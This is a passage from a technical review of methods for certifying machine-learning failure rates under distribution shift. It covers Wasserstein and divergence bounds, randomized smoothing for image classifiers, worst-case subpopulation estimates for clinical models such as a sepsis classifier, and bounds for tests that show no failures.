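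The allowance shrinks more slowly if inputs crowd the boundary of A. Suppose that the share of passing inputs within a small distance t of failure is bt, for some constant b. Moving all inputs up to distance m costs bm²/2 on average. Setting this equal to δ gives m = √(2δ/b), and the failure rate rises by bm, or

√(2bδ)

With b = 0.1, meaning that 1% of inputs lie within 0.1 of failure, a radius of δ = 0.001 adds 1.4 percentage points to the failure rate. Making the radius a hundred times smaller reduces the increase only tenfold, to 0.14 points. If the same system had no passing inputs within 0.1 of failure, the smaller radius would add at most 0.01 points. When inputs are crowded near failure, the increase is proportional to δ^(2/3) at order 2 and to δ at order infinity.

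### Distance to failure for a neural network

To use any of these formulas, the analyst must be able to measure the distance from an input to the nearest failure. Chen and colleagues give this distance in closed form for linear rules. If a system fails when a weighted sum of its inputs is zero or less, the distance is the sum divided by a norm of the weights. If it fails when any one of several such sums is zero or less, the distance is the smallest of the distances calculated for each sum.

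Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, so in principle an analyst could find the nearest failure by checking each region. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, so this is impractical for large networks. Analysts instead either search for nearby failures or prove that there are none.

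An attack searches for a failing input by changing an input step by step, often following the gradient of the network's output. The failing input it finds may not be the nearest one, so an attack can overestimate the distance to failure but never underestimate it. Overestimated distances make the adversary's moves look larger than they need to be, so the computed worst-case rate is too low. That rate is therefore not a certificate, however many attacks the analyst tries.

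A verifier proves that no failing input exists within some distance of x, so the proved distance can't exceed the true one. Since (1 − λc)⁺ can only rise when c falls, putting proved distances into the dual formula gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case failure rate. If the verifier proves nothing about an input, the analyst sets its distance to zero and counts it as a failure. For larger networks, similar lower bounds on the distance can come from a limit on how fast the output changes or from averaging the network's answers over random noise.

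The earlier test of 1,000 inputs, with a true worst case of 2.4%, shows the size of both errors. Suppose an attack misses the failures at distance 0.1 and finds others at distance 0.5 instead, but gets all its other distances right. The budget of 5 then covers moving ten inputs, and the computed rate is 2.0%. Now suppose a verifier proves only half the true distance for every input. Moving the five nearest inputs then appears to use 0.25 of the budget, the remaining 4.75 covers 19 more, and the bound is 3.4%. Moving the attack's ten inputs to the failures it found is a shift within the budget, so the true worst case must be at least 2.0%. An analyst with both results therefore knows that the true worst case lies between 2.0% and 3.4%.

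The margin bound reduces the work because the verifier only has to determine, for each input, whether a failing input exists within m. Sampling error is also easy to include. If a verifier clears all of 10,000 random inputs for m = 0.5, the binomial upper limit on the share of inputs within 0.5 of failure is 0.03% at 95% confidence. With an order-1 radius of 0.001, the certified failure rate is 0.03% + 0.2%, or 0.23%. The sample is used only to estimate that share, and the ball is centred on P itself.

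For a classifier, the distance to failure also depends on how the correct label changes with the input. Analysts usually keep the label fixed, which amounts to setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. A picture of a cat then counts as a failure once the classifier stops answering "cat", even if the adversary has altered it to show a dog. Counting such cases makes the distance to failure too short and the bound too high, but the bound is still valid for changes that don't affect the correct label. The effect is greatest for order-1 balls, because they let the adversary move a few inputs very far. If the correct label of an unchanged picture differs between test and use, the shift is infinitely large and the certificate doesn't cover it.

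## Certified accuracy when images are altered

The exact distance to failure is impractical to compute for an image classifier with millions of weights. An analyst can still get a Wasserstein certificate by limiting how fast the loss changes as the image changes, or by running the model on randomly altered images, which imposes such a limit for any network. Both approaches keep the correct label fixed.

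### Limits on slope and curvature

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its value changes by at most K times the distance its input moves. If this holds for the loss, and a coupling moves images by δ on average, then

mean loss under Q ≤ mean loss under P + Kδ

The 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant K, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the failure set. If a model fails on every input at or above a cutoff and all test inputs lie 0.001 below it, moving each input by 0.001 raises the failure rate from 0 to 100%. An analyst can replace the jump with a ramp that equals 1 on failures and falls to 0 at distance m from them. The ramp has slope 1/m, and the resulting bound is the dual formula from the ruin example with λ = 1/m. But computing the ramp again requires the distance to failure. For a network, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, divided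 by the gap's Lipschitz constant, gives a lower limit on that distance. This constant is often very large for deep networks.

Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the curvature of the loss instead. For a budget of δ² on the average squared displacement, Wasserstein duality gives

worst-case mean loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of: λδ² + E[ max over z of ( loss(z) − λ|z − X|² ) ]

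The inner maximum is the largest value, over all alterations of image X, of the loss minus λ times the squared size of the alteration. A network's loss has many local peaks, and a search that stops at a lower one gives a bound that is too small. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of the loss. If λ is at least L, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so only one peak remains and gradient ascent can find it. The bound is then valid, but it contains a term of at least Lδ², even where a smaller λ would have given a tighter bound. The method also excludes ReLUs, the units that replace negative values with zero, because their gradient jumps at zero.

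L can grow very quickly with depth. Weber and colleagues give a formula for L for the Jensen–Shannon loss, which compares predicted class probabilities with the correct label and ranges from 0 to 1. For ten layers of smooth units, the formula gives an L of 3.6 if no layer can increase the difference between two inputs, and about 1.2 million if every layer can double it. With δ = 0.01, the term Lδ² is 0.0004 in the first case and 118 in the second. Even a useful bound on this loss only weakly limits the failure rate. With two classes, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.31, so a mean loss of 0.1 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 32%.

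### A sensitivity constant from verification tools

In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) propose using neural network verification tools to obtain the constant L₁L₂ in a bound on the loss after a shift. Under covariate shift, their theorem bounds the mean loss under Q by the mean loss under P plus ρL₁L₂. Here ρ limits the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions, L₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output, and L₂ limits how fast the output changes with the input. L₂ comes from the weights or from bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. This takes little computation. For a network with 50 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs, they count about 48,000 multiply-and-add steps for four passes. The paper has worked examples but no experiments, so it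 doesn't show how large the constant would be for a real image classifier.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the correct label is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it, and a model always outputs 0, so that L₂ is zero. Under P, 99% of inputs are at 0.49 and 1% are at 0.51. Moving all of them to 0.51 is a covariate shift with a Wasserstein distance of about 0.02. The theorem limits the error to 1%, but the model is now wrong on every input. The proof compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the first input's label. The inequality holds if each input keeps its label when it is moved, as altered images do, and the paper's example of a one-dimensional linear model also keeps the labels unchanged.

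The paper also wrongly infers a limit on the output's slope from limits on its range. This inference is invalid because a function can stay between 0 and 0.01 and still be arbitrarily steep. The certificate therefore needs a value of L₂ from a method that bounds slopes directly.

### Random changes to the input

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, need no constant from the network. Before classifying an image x, they replace it with a random variant drawn from a smoothing distribution S(x), for example x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let e(x) be the probability that the model then gives the wrong answer. The proof compares e at two images x and x′ with the same label:

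1. A wrong answer is an event, and its probability can differ between S(x) and S(x′) by at most their total variation distance.
2. This distance is at most ψ(d), where d is the distance between x and x′ and ψ is an increasing, concave function that depends only on the noise.
3. If a coupling pairs images from P and Q at an average distance of at most ε, the failure rates differ by at most the average of ψ(d). Because ψ is concave, this average is at most ψ(ε).

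The failure rate under Q is therefore at most p + ψ(ε), and for Gaussian noise

ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2 σ) )

which is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ε/(2σ) of zero. A radius of 0.1σ adds 4.0 percentage points to the failure rate, 0.5σ adds 20 points and σ adds 38. The argument works for any network and for the 0-1 loss.

Here p is the failure rate of the randomized model. The certificate does not cover the original model deployed without noise. Adding noise usually lowers accuracy, and the randomized model can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A majority vote over many noisy copies of an image can fail only if e(x) is at least one half, so the vote's failure rate is at most twice the bound.

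Evaluation takes little compute because each test image needs only one noisy copy. Kumar and colleagues computed each certificate in about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples and a binomial confidence limit at 99.9%. However, CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. If the samples came from these, each image appeared about ten times, and the limit accounts for randomness in the noise but not fully for the choice of images. At an accuracy near 88%, that choice alone can require a margin of up to about one percentage point, compared with 0.3 points for 100,000 independent images.

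The theorem limits the difference in both directions, so a measurement on Q also limits the failure rate on P. Kumar and colleagues apply this to "unlearnable" datasets, whose owners alter each image slightly so that models trained on the data fail on unaltered images. A randomized model's accuracy on unaltered images can be at most ψ(ε) lower than its accuracy on held-out altered images. This defense worked in their tests but substantially reduced overall accuracy.

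### Distance in color space

A slight change in lighting can alter every pixel, so it is large when measured pixel by pixel. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure distance in the parameters of a transformation. Their color shift multiplies the red, green and blue values of an image by 2 raised to a separate exponent for each color, then rescales the image so its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector of exponents that turns one into the other. The noise is also a random color shift. The proof requires that two successive shifts equal a single shift by the sum of their exponents, so that altering the image only moves the center of the noise.

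Suppose the lighting halves the green values in every photograph, which is a color shift of size 1. With σ = 10, one of the settings in the experiments, accuracy can fall by at most 4.0 points. If green values are around 0.5, the same shift changes each of the 1,024 pixels by about 0.25, for a total Euclidean distance of about 8. With pixel noise of σ = 0.4, the certificate guarantees nothing at that distance.

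The experiments used ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the smoothing noise, the largest fall in accuracy for a shift of size 1, and the best certified accuracy where it doesn't depend on distance.

| Alteration | Random change to each image | Largest fall at distance 1 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Gaussian exponents, σ = 10 | 4.0 points | Falls with distance |
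| Color | One channel kept at random | None | 87.1% at every distance |
| Hue | Random rotation of the color wheel | None | 87.9% at every distance |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform exponents from 0 to 12 | 8.3 points | Falls with distance |

In the second and third rows, the noise removes the information that the shift changes. After a random rotation of all hues, an image and its hue-shifted version have the same distribution, so the model fails equally often on both. A deterministic classifier that ignores hue would have the same guarantee. Gaussian noise with σ = 10 has a similar effect on color. It typically changes the ratio between two channels by a factor of several hundred, so the model receives little more than one channel.

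These certificates also cover alterations chosen separately for each image to cause errors. Kumar and colleagues compared the certified accuracy with accuracy measured on randomly altered images. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary model without noise.

The guarantee covers only a very narrow set of shifts. The distance between two images is infinite if no color shift turns one into the other, so a single blurred photograph in a million makes the average distance infinite. Even a rise in the share of black cats has this effect, because no color shift turns a tabby into a black cat. If such images make up at most a share s and the rest are within ε of P, the failure rate is at most (1 − s)(p + ψ(ε)) + s, by the same reasoning as for new kinds of prompt. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances of this kind may not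 suit shifts such as changes in weather, facial expressions or user preferences.

### Hellinger and Wasserstein bounds on the same shift

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, one from Sinha and colleagues and one from Zac Cranko and colleagues that uses a Lipschitz constant. They tested small networks with the Jensen–Shannon loss on artificial data. The data had two equally common classes, each normally distributed in the plane with standard deviation 1 in every direction, one centered at (2, 0) and the other at (−2, 0). Moving every point by the same vector of length δ gives an order-2 Wasserstein distance of δ and a Hellinger distance of √(1 − exp(−δ²/8)), so all the certificates can be compared on the same shift. The bound of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as δ grew. Both Wasserstein bounds became looser as the networks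 grew wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed because it depends only on the mean and variance of the loss.

The Wasserstein bounds may have been loose because of the constants rather than the ball. A classifier that checks only the sign of the first coordinate avoids this problem, since its distance to failure is known exactly. It fails on 2.3% of the points. For each of three shifts, the table gives the exact worst-case failure rate in the smallest ball that contains the shift.

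| Shift | Actual failure rate | Hellinger ball | Order-2 Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points move by 0.1 along the first coordinate | 2.3% | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| All points move by 0.1 along the second coordinate, whose standard deviation is now 0.01 | 2.3% | 100% | 8.4% |
| The classes change from 50:50 to 60:40 | 2.3% | 6.2% | 100% |

The Hellinger ball is the better choice in the first row, which resembles the published comparison. In the second row, the data are so thin in the direction of the shift that the old and new distributions hardly overlap. Brightening every photograph by one shade is more like this case. In the third row, the Wasserstein distance is infinite because no point can change its label. A test built on translations of broad normal distributions therefore can't show which ball is better for images. The supports in the third row overlap completely, although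 Kumar and colleagues reject divergences on the grounds that out-of-distribution shifts have "non-overlapping support" by definition.

Real shifts often combine both kinds of change. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train classifiers against a set that allows a Wasserstein shift followed by a KL shift. They swap the arguments of the KL divergence so the second step can add new inputs. If the Wasserstein step can raise the failure rate to 5%, a KL budget of 0.01 nats raises the bound to 8.7%.

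Liu and colleagues include the KL step to allow for sampling error, and report that training with it reduces overfitting. Their guarantee is much harder to use as a certificate, because it requires more training images than the number of small balls needed to cover the space of images. They consider this practical because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent directions, but covering a 26-dimensional ball of diameter 1 takes more than 10¹⁸ balls of radius 0.1. With a KL budget of 0.01, the guarantee would need over 10²⁰ images.

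### Rare failures

All of these methods do worse when failures are rare. In the artificial data, moving the class centers apart until p is 0.01% and shifting all points by 0.1 gives an actual failure rate of 0.011%, while the Hellinger bound is 0.36% and the Wasserstein bound is 0.89%. A Lipschitz certificate adds Kδ however small p is, so limiting the increase to 0.1 percentage points at this radius requires a K of at most 0.01. The noise-based certificate has the same weakness because its extra term ψ(ε) doesn't depend on p.

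The order-1 budget is part of the problem because an adversary can use it all on a few images. Suppose every image has a 0.01% chance of failure under noise, and all the failures lie in one direction. An adversary with an average budget of 0.1σ can move 2% of the images by 5σ each, and about 90% of these then fail. The overall failure rate is 1.8%, so the certified 4.0% is only about twice what this adversary can achieve.

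Higher orders prevent this, and Gaussian noise gives certificates for them too. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) uses the noise to obtain a Wasserstein certificate that is easy to optimize. With noise, the curvature constant L of e(x) is at most 0.484/σ² for every network. Since e(x) is also never negative, moving an image by t can raise e(x) to at most (√e(x) + t√(L/2))². Averaging over an order-2 coupling gives the second formula in the table below. At order infinity, every image moves by at most δ, and the failure rate is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The third and fourth columns give bounds for a radius of 0.1σ.

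| Order | Bound on the failure rate | p = 0.01% | p = 0.0001% | Largest radius for a bound of 0.1% when p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p + erf(δ/(2√2 σ)) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.0023σ |
| 2 | (√p + 0.49 δ/σ)² | 0.35% | 0.25% | 0.044σ |
| Infinity | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + δ/σ) | 0.015% | 0.00016% | 0.63σ |

For color shifts with σ = 10, the order-1 radius in the last column corresponds to changing the strength of one channel by 1.6% in every image. At order infinity, the limit applies to each image separately, but the permitted exponent is about 6, which would let a channel become more than 70 times as strong.

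Only certificates based on invariance add nothing to the failure rate on unshifted images, however small that rate is. If a model that randomizes hue made no errors on 100,000 independent test images, its certified failure rate would be 0.007% at 99.9% confidence for every change of hue. The best hue model in the CIFAR-10 experiments had a certified failure rate of 12.1%, almost all of it from errors it already makes on unshifted images.

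## Clinical models and inference about the worst case

A hospital that considers buying a diagnostic model usually worries about changes it can describe, such as older patients or doctors who order more laboratory tests. A divergence ball allows these changes but also many others that the hospital could rule out. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator name the variables whose distribution may change. They then estimate the worst case from a single set of test patients and put a confidence interval on it. (An evaluator who already has some data from the new hospital can estimate the failure rate there directly, for example with the methods of Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*.)

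### Naming what may change

The evaluator chooses shifting variables W and fixed variables Z. The distribution of Z stays the same, while the distribution of W may change among patients with the same Z. The distribution of all remaining variables given W and Z also stays the same. An evaluator studying a new testing policy could use W to record whether a doctor ordered a test, and include the patient's age and disease status in Z.

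The evaluator also chooses s, the smallest share of patients that a subpopulation may contain. The worst case is the highest mean loss on any subpopulation of at least this size that keeps the original distribution of Z and whose membership depends only on W and Z. Equivalently, the density of W given Z may increase by a factor of at most 1/s.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of patients and s is 20%. If the subpopulation can depend on anything, including whether the model fails, it can contain every failure, and the bound is 2%/0.2 = 10%. If only the age distribution can change, and the failure rate is at most 4% at every age, the bound is at most 4% for any s.

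A made-up example shows the effect of each choice. Suppose 20% of the patients are over 70, and doctors order a certain test for 10% of the patients in each age group. Among the older patients, the model fails on 13% of those with a test and 3% of those without, or 4% overall. Among the younger ones, the rates are 6% and 1%, or 1.5% overall.

| What may change | What stays fixed | Failure rate in the worst 20% |
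|---|---|---|
| Everything, including which patients the model fails on | Nothing | 10% |
| Age and test orders | Nothing | 5.2% |
| Test orders | Age | 4.4% |
| Age | Nothing | 4.0% |

When only test orders change, the worst fifth of each age group consists of all the tested patients and an equal number of untested ones, as in a hospital that tests half of its patients instead of a tenth. The failure rate there is 4.4%, which is above the 4.0% bound for changes in age because that bound doesn't cover a new testing policy. Letting fewer variables shift gives a tighter bound, but it holds only if the other variables don't shift.

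The choice of fixed variables also determines whether the worst case describes a change that a hospital could make. Suppose doctors order the test for patients who look ill, but the records don't include this information. Giving tested patients more weight would also increase the share of patients who look ill, which a new testing policy would not do. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore require Z to contain enough variables to account for such common causes before anyone interprets the shift as a policy change. They also note that re-weighting emergency patients can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events never seen in an emergency department occur.

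### Estimating a rate that nobody observes

The worst case depends on μ(w, z), the mean loss among patients with W = w and Z = z. For a 0-1 loss, this is the failure rate for that kind of patient. An evaluator who knew μ could rank the patients by it within each value of Z and average the highest share s. The dual formula expresses the same calculation as a minimization over functions η of the fixed variables:

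worst case = min over η of: E[ (μ(W, Z) − η(Z))⁺ / s + η(Z) ]

The best η(z) is the threshold that μ exceeds for a share s of the patients with Z = z. If the evaluator fixes no variables, η is a single number and the worst case is the average of the values of μ above it, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

Test records contain each patient's loss but not μ, so the evaluator has to estimate μ by regressing the loss on W and Z. Inserting the fitted values into the dual formula gives the plug-in estimate, which can be too high or too low. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% in each of ten equally large age groups, and the evaluator has 500 patients from each. The observed rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the two highest average about 2.8%. The plug-in estimate for s = 20% is then about 2.8%, although the true worst case is 2%. Many machine-learning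 regressions instead make the estimate too low, because they pull unusual values towards the average. If the true rates are 4% in the worst fifth of patients and 1.5% elsewhere, a regression might predict 3% and 1.75%, and the plug-in estimate would be 3% instead of 4%.

Subbaswamy and colleagues correct the estimate with a term that compares predictions and outcomes:

average over patients of: h × (loss − predicted loss) / s

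where h is 1 for patients whose predicted loss reaches the threshold and 0 for the rest. The correction is about −0.8 points in the first example and +1 point in the second, so both estimates become right on average. If the threshold selects exactly a share s of the patients, the predictions cancel, and the corrected estimate is just the average loss of the selected patients.

This works only if the evaluator measures the losses on patients who were not used to fit the regression. Otherwise, the chance failures that put a group among the worst would also count towards its loss. The evaluator therefore splits the patients into several folds, fits the regression and the threshold on all but one, computes the estimate on the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. The final estimate is the average over the folds.

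After the correction, regression errors matter only if they select the wrong patients. A small error in μ misplaces only patients close to the threshold, and exchanging two such patients hardly changes the average. The resulting error is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the regression error. Statisticians call an estimator "debiased" if errors in its fitted parts have no first-order effect on it. The proof assumes that the largest regression error shrinks faster than N^(−1/3) as the number of patients N grows, which is a weaker requirement than the N^(−1/2) rate at which the error of an ordinary average shrinks.

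The proof also assumes that no large group of patients ties at the threshold. Ties are common when W contains only yes-or-no variables, so Subbaswamy and colleagues break them by adding a random number between 0 and 0.00001 to each prediction. This changes the worst case by at most 0.00001.

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ/√N, where σ² is the estimated variance of one patient's contribution. For a failure rate, the interval is about as wide as one for an ordinary average over the selected patients. With 10,000 patients and a worst-case rate of 4%, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points for s = 20% and 3.8 percentage points for s = 1%.

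Such an interval is weaker evidence than a binomial limit, which is valid for any sample size, because the interval's 95% coverage holds only for large samples and a sufficiently accurate regression. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a regression may smooth over a small group with a high loss. If it does, it selects the wrong patients, and the estimate tends to be too low.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) proves guarantees for finite samples. One of them depends on how well the regression predicts new cases but not on its complexity, so it also applies to large neural networks. However, it contains an unspecified constant C, and its sampling term shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size. With 10,000 patients, five folds, s = 20% and 95% confidence, that term is 2.6C for a loss between 0 and 1. Since a failure rate cannot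 exceed 1, the guarantee is vacuous unless C is below about 0.4.

The estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is debiased, even if the published proof contains the errors that Li and colleagues see in it. Li and colleagues write that the estimator "does not appear debiased", because it estimates the threshold η separately from μ, but a small error in η has no first-order effect. Raising η by a small amount d adds d to the second term of the dual formula and lowers the first term by d, because a share s of the patients lie above the threshold and the formula divides by s.

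### A sepsis model in two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. Their data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, Hospital A, and 2.1% of these patients had sepsis. They evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients, letting the distribution of test orders shift while keeping the distribution of age, sex and sepsis status fixed.

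As the subpopulations became smaller, the estimated accuracy fell and the share of patients with a test rose. In the worst 39%, doctors had ordered a test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% in the whole sample. Doctors at Hospital B, in the same network, also ordered a test for 23% of patients. The model's accuracy there was close to the estimate for the worst 39% and well within its 95% interval.

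Subbaswamy and colleagues picked 39% to match the ordering rate at Hospital B, so the comparison doesn't show that an evaluator could have chosen the right size beforehand. The evaluation also kept the sepsis rate fixed, but the rate differed between the hospitals and was 2.8% at Hospital B. This difference may explain part of the lower accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure when so few patients have sepsis. The share with sepsis stays at 2.1% in every subpopulation that the evaluation allows, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of patients in each one. An evaluator concerned about missed cases would have to count them separately.

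The study also compared the random forest with a second one, trained on data re-weighted so that test orders were nearly unrelated to sepsis and demographics. The second model was significantly more accurate on its own worst subpopulations when s was 10% or less. The original model did significantly better than qSOFA, a simple score that hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse, at every subpopulation size, even though the method had chosen subpopulations on which the model did badly.

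In the smaller worst-case subpopulations, test orders were less correlated with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, and suggest that a regulator could use such findings to write a warning label. They consider the loss of accuracy small even when the ordering rate doubles.

### Treatments, doses and satellite images

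The debiased approach draws on work about whether a study's results apply to other populations. In *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, Jeong and Namkoong (2020) estimate the least favorable average treatment effect over all subpopulations of at least a given size. They assume that people with the same recorded characteristics respond the same way before and after the shift. Since nobody is both treated and untreated, their correction also uses each person's probability of receiving the treatment.

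An average effect can be fragile even if it has the desired sign. Suppose a treatment is meant to lower some outcome, and its effects are normally distributed across people with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Without the tenth of the people who benefit most, the average effect is +0.095. (Jeong and Namkoong give 0.184, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

In their first application, they estimated how enrollment in Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, affected visits to a doctor. They used 82,993 survey responses from 2009 and 396 background variables. The average effect was positive and significant at the 99% level, but the effect for the worst 80% of the population was not significant. In later surveys, the average effect was not significant either. Groups with larger effects, such as recent immigrants, had become a smaller share of the population.

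They also studied 20,783 answers to a question about public spending, which used the word "welfare" for some respondents and "assistance to the poor" for others. The wording had a significant effect in every subpopulation that made up at least 20% of the population. Estimates of the effect for particular kinds of respondents differed by factors of up to 25 between regression methods, but the worst-case estimates were similar.

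Jeong and Namkoong prove that no regular estimator has a lower variance than theirs in large samples. A planner can use this variance, σ², to decide how many people to enroll. A study needs about 6.2σ²/ε² participants to detect a worst-case effect of size ε with 80% power in a test at the 5% level. The variance grows as the subpopulations become smaller.

Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They had data on 4,788 patients and let all recorded characteristics shift. They set the smallest subpopulation at 5%, the share of the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over. A linear model did about as well as random forests and other complex models at every subpopulation size. But every model's loss on the worst 5% was much higher than its average loss, up to six times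 as high.

The other experiment used four models that recognize land use in satellite images. All four had an accuracy of about 60% on images from 2003 to 2013. One was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The other three were first trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Loss, 2003–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
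| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance across domains | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, the DenseNet trained for invariance had the lowest average loss, but CLIP had by far the lowest worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by place, time and weather. CLIP then performed best on the later images, especially those from Africa. Choosing a model by its worst-case loss on the earlier images would therefore have worked better than choosing by average loss. This is one comparison of four models, and it supports the ranking but not the size of the estimated losses.

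### Shifts as changes to a mechanism

A limit on the size of a subpopulation still allows changes that no hospital would make. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) demonstrates this with simulated patients, half of whom are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. For any subpopulation size s below 0.27, the worst subpopulation with the same share of sick patients contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. A seemingly moderate size of 20% therefore allows for a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick patients.

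Thams and colleagues instead define a shift as a change in the parameters of a mechanism. In this example, the log-odds of a test rise by δ₀ for healthy patients and by δ₁ for sick ones. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds. The evaluator limits the size of both parameters and can also limit the difference between them to exclude hospitals that prefer to test healthy patients.

An evaluator can estimate the loss for given parameters by re-weighting the patients, but a few very large weights can make this estimate unreliable. Finding the worst parameters is also hard, because the loss can have several peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function. For a single parameter δ that changes the log-odds equally for everyone,

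mean loss after the shift ≈ mean loss + gδ + ½hδ²

Here g is the average covariance between the loss and the test order (1 or 0) among patients with the same fixed variables. It is positive if the model does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones. h is the same average covariance, but with the test order replaced by the squared difference between the order and its probability. The evaluator can estimate both from the original data without density ratios.

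In the earlier example with two age groups, g is 0.54 percentage points and h is 0.43. Doubling the odds of a test raises the ordering rate from 10% to 18%. The approximation then gives a failure rate of 2.48%, and the exact rate is 2.49%. If doctors test half of all patients, the approximation gives 4.2% and the exact rate is 4.4%. If a hospital can argue that the odds will at most double, it therefore has a bound of 2.5%, compared with 4.4% for the worst 20%.

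The approximation error grows with the size of the shift, and Thams and colleagues derive an upper bound on it. The true loss can be higher than the approximation, as it is here, so the result is a certificate only if the evaluator adds this bound. The quadratic form is useful because an efficient algorithm can find its maximum over all shifts within a given distance of zero, even with many parameters.

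One test of the quadratic method used a classifier that predicts gender from artificial images of faces. The mechanisms that determined attributes such as baldness and lipstick had 31 parameters in total, and the length of the parameter vector could be at most 2. Over 100 simulated test sets, accuracy was 91.2% before the shift and averaged 87.4% under the shifts that the quadratic method found. A search with re-weighted data took about 200 times as long, and accuracy averaged 88.9% under the shifts it found. The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96% of the simulations.

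The re-weighting method predicted an accuracy of 82.1% for the shifts it found, but the actual accuracy was 88.9%. Searching for the lowest estimate favors parameters whose estimates are too low by chance, much as the plug-in method picks age groups whose samples happen to show low accuracy. The quadratic method predicted 86.3% for the shifts it found, about one point too low.

In a typical case, the worst shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of young men who were bald from 38% to 21%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size did as much harm. When Thams and colleagues allowed a shift vector of length 8, accuracy fell by 23 points on average. They warn that a worst case over chosen parameters can give false confidence if the real shift involves changes those parameters don't cover.

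### When the test contains no failures

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found no training method that consistently improved clinical models for their worst-served patient groups. The groups were small and the events rare, so the performance estimates were imprecise and real differences may have gone unnoticed.

The extreme case is a test without any failures. Every loss is then zero, the regression predicts zero everywhere, and the estimated variance is zero as well. The debiased 95% interval shrinks to the single value 0%, which is clearly wrong. The evaluator has to use an exact limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

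p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

A sample of 10,000 emergency patients with a sepsis rate of 2.1% contains about 210 cases. If a model missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 1.4%. For the worst 20% of sepsis patients, the limit would be five times as high, or 7.1%.

Naming the shifting variables doesn't help here. If patients over 80 make up a fifth of the sepsis cases, the sample contains 42 of them, and seeing no failures among them again gives a limit of about 7%. To get a lower limit, the evaluator needs outside knowledge, for example that the model can't be much worse for one age group than for another.

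Other bounds increase the limit of 3/n in different ways. In the table below, each radius is the size of the change in test orders between the two hospitals, from 11% to 23%, measured by the corresponding distance.

| Bound | No failures in 3,000 tests | In 300,000 | In 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| Density ratio, 2.09 | 0.21% | 0.0021% | 0.000021% |
| Chi-square, 0.147 | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.012% |
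| KL, 0.058 nats | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Hellinger, 0.115 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Total variation, 0.12 | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

As with the dosage shift, the Hellinger and total variation bounds soon stop improving. Further testing is then worthwhile only if the evaluator can justify a smaller radius or a different kind of limit, such as a parametric one. For example, if the odds of a test at most double or halve and nothing else changes, no patient's density ratio exceeds 2, and the bound is at most 6/n.

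## Choosing the radius

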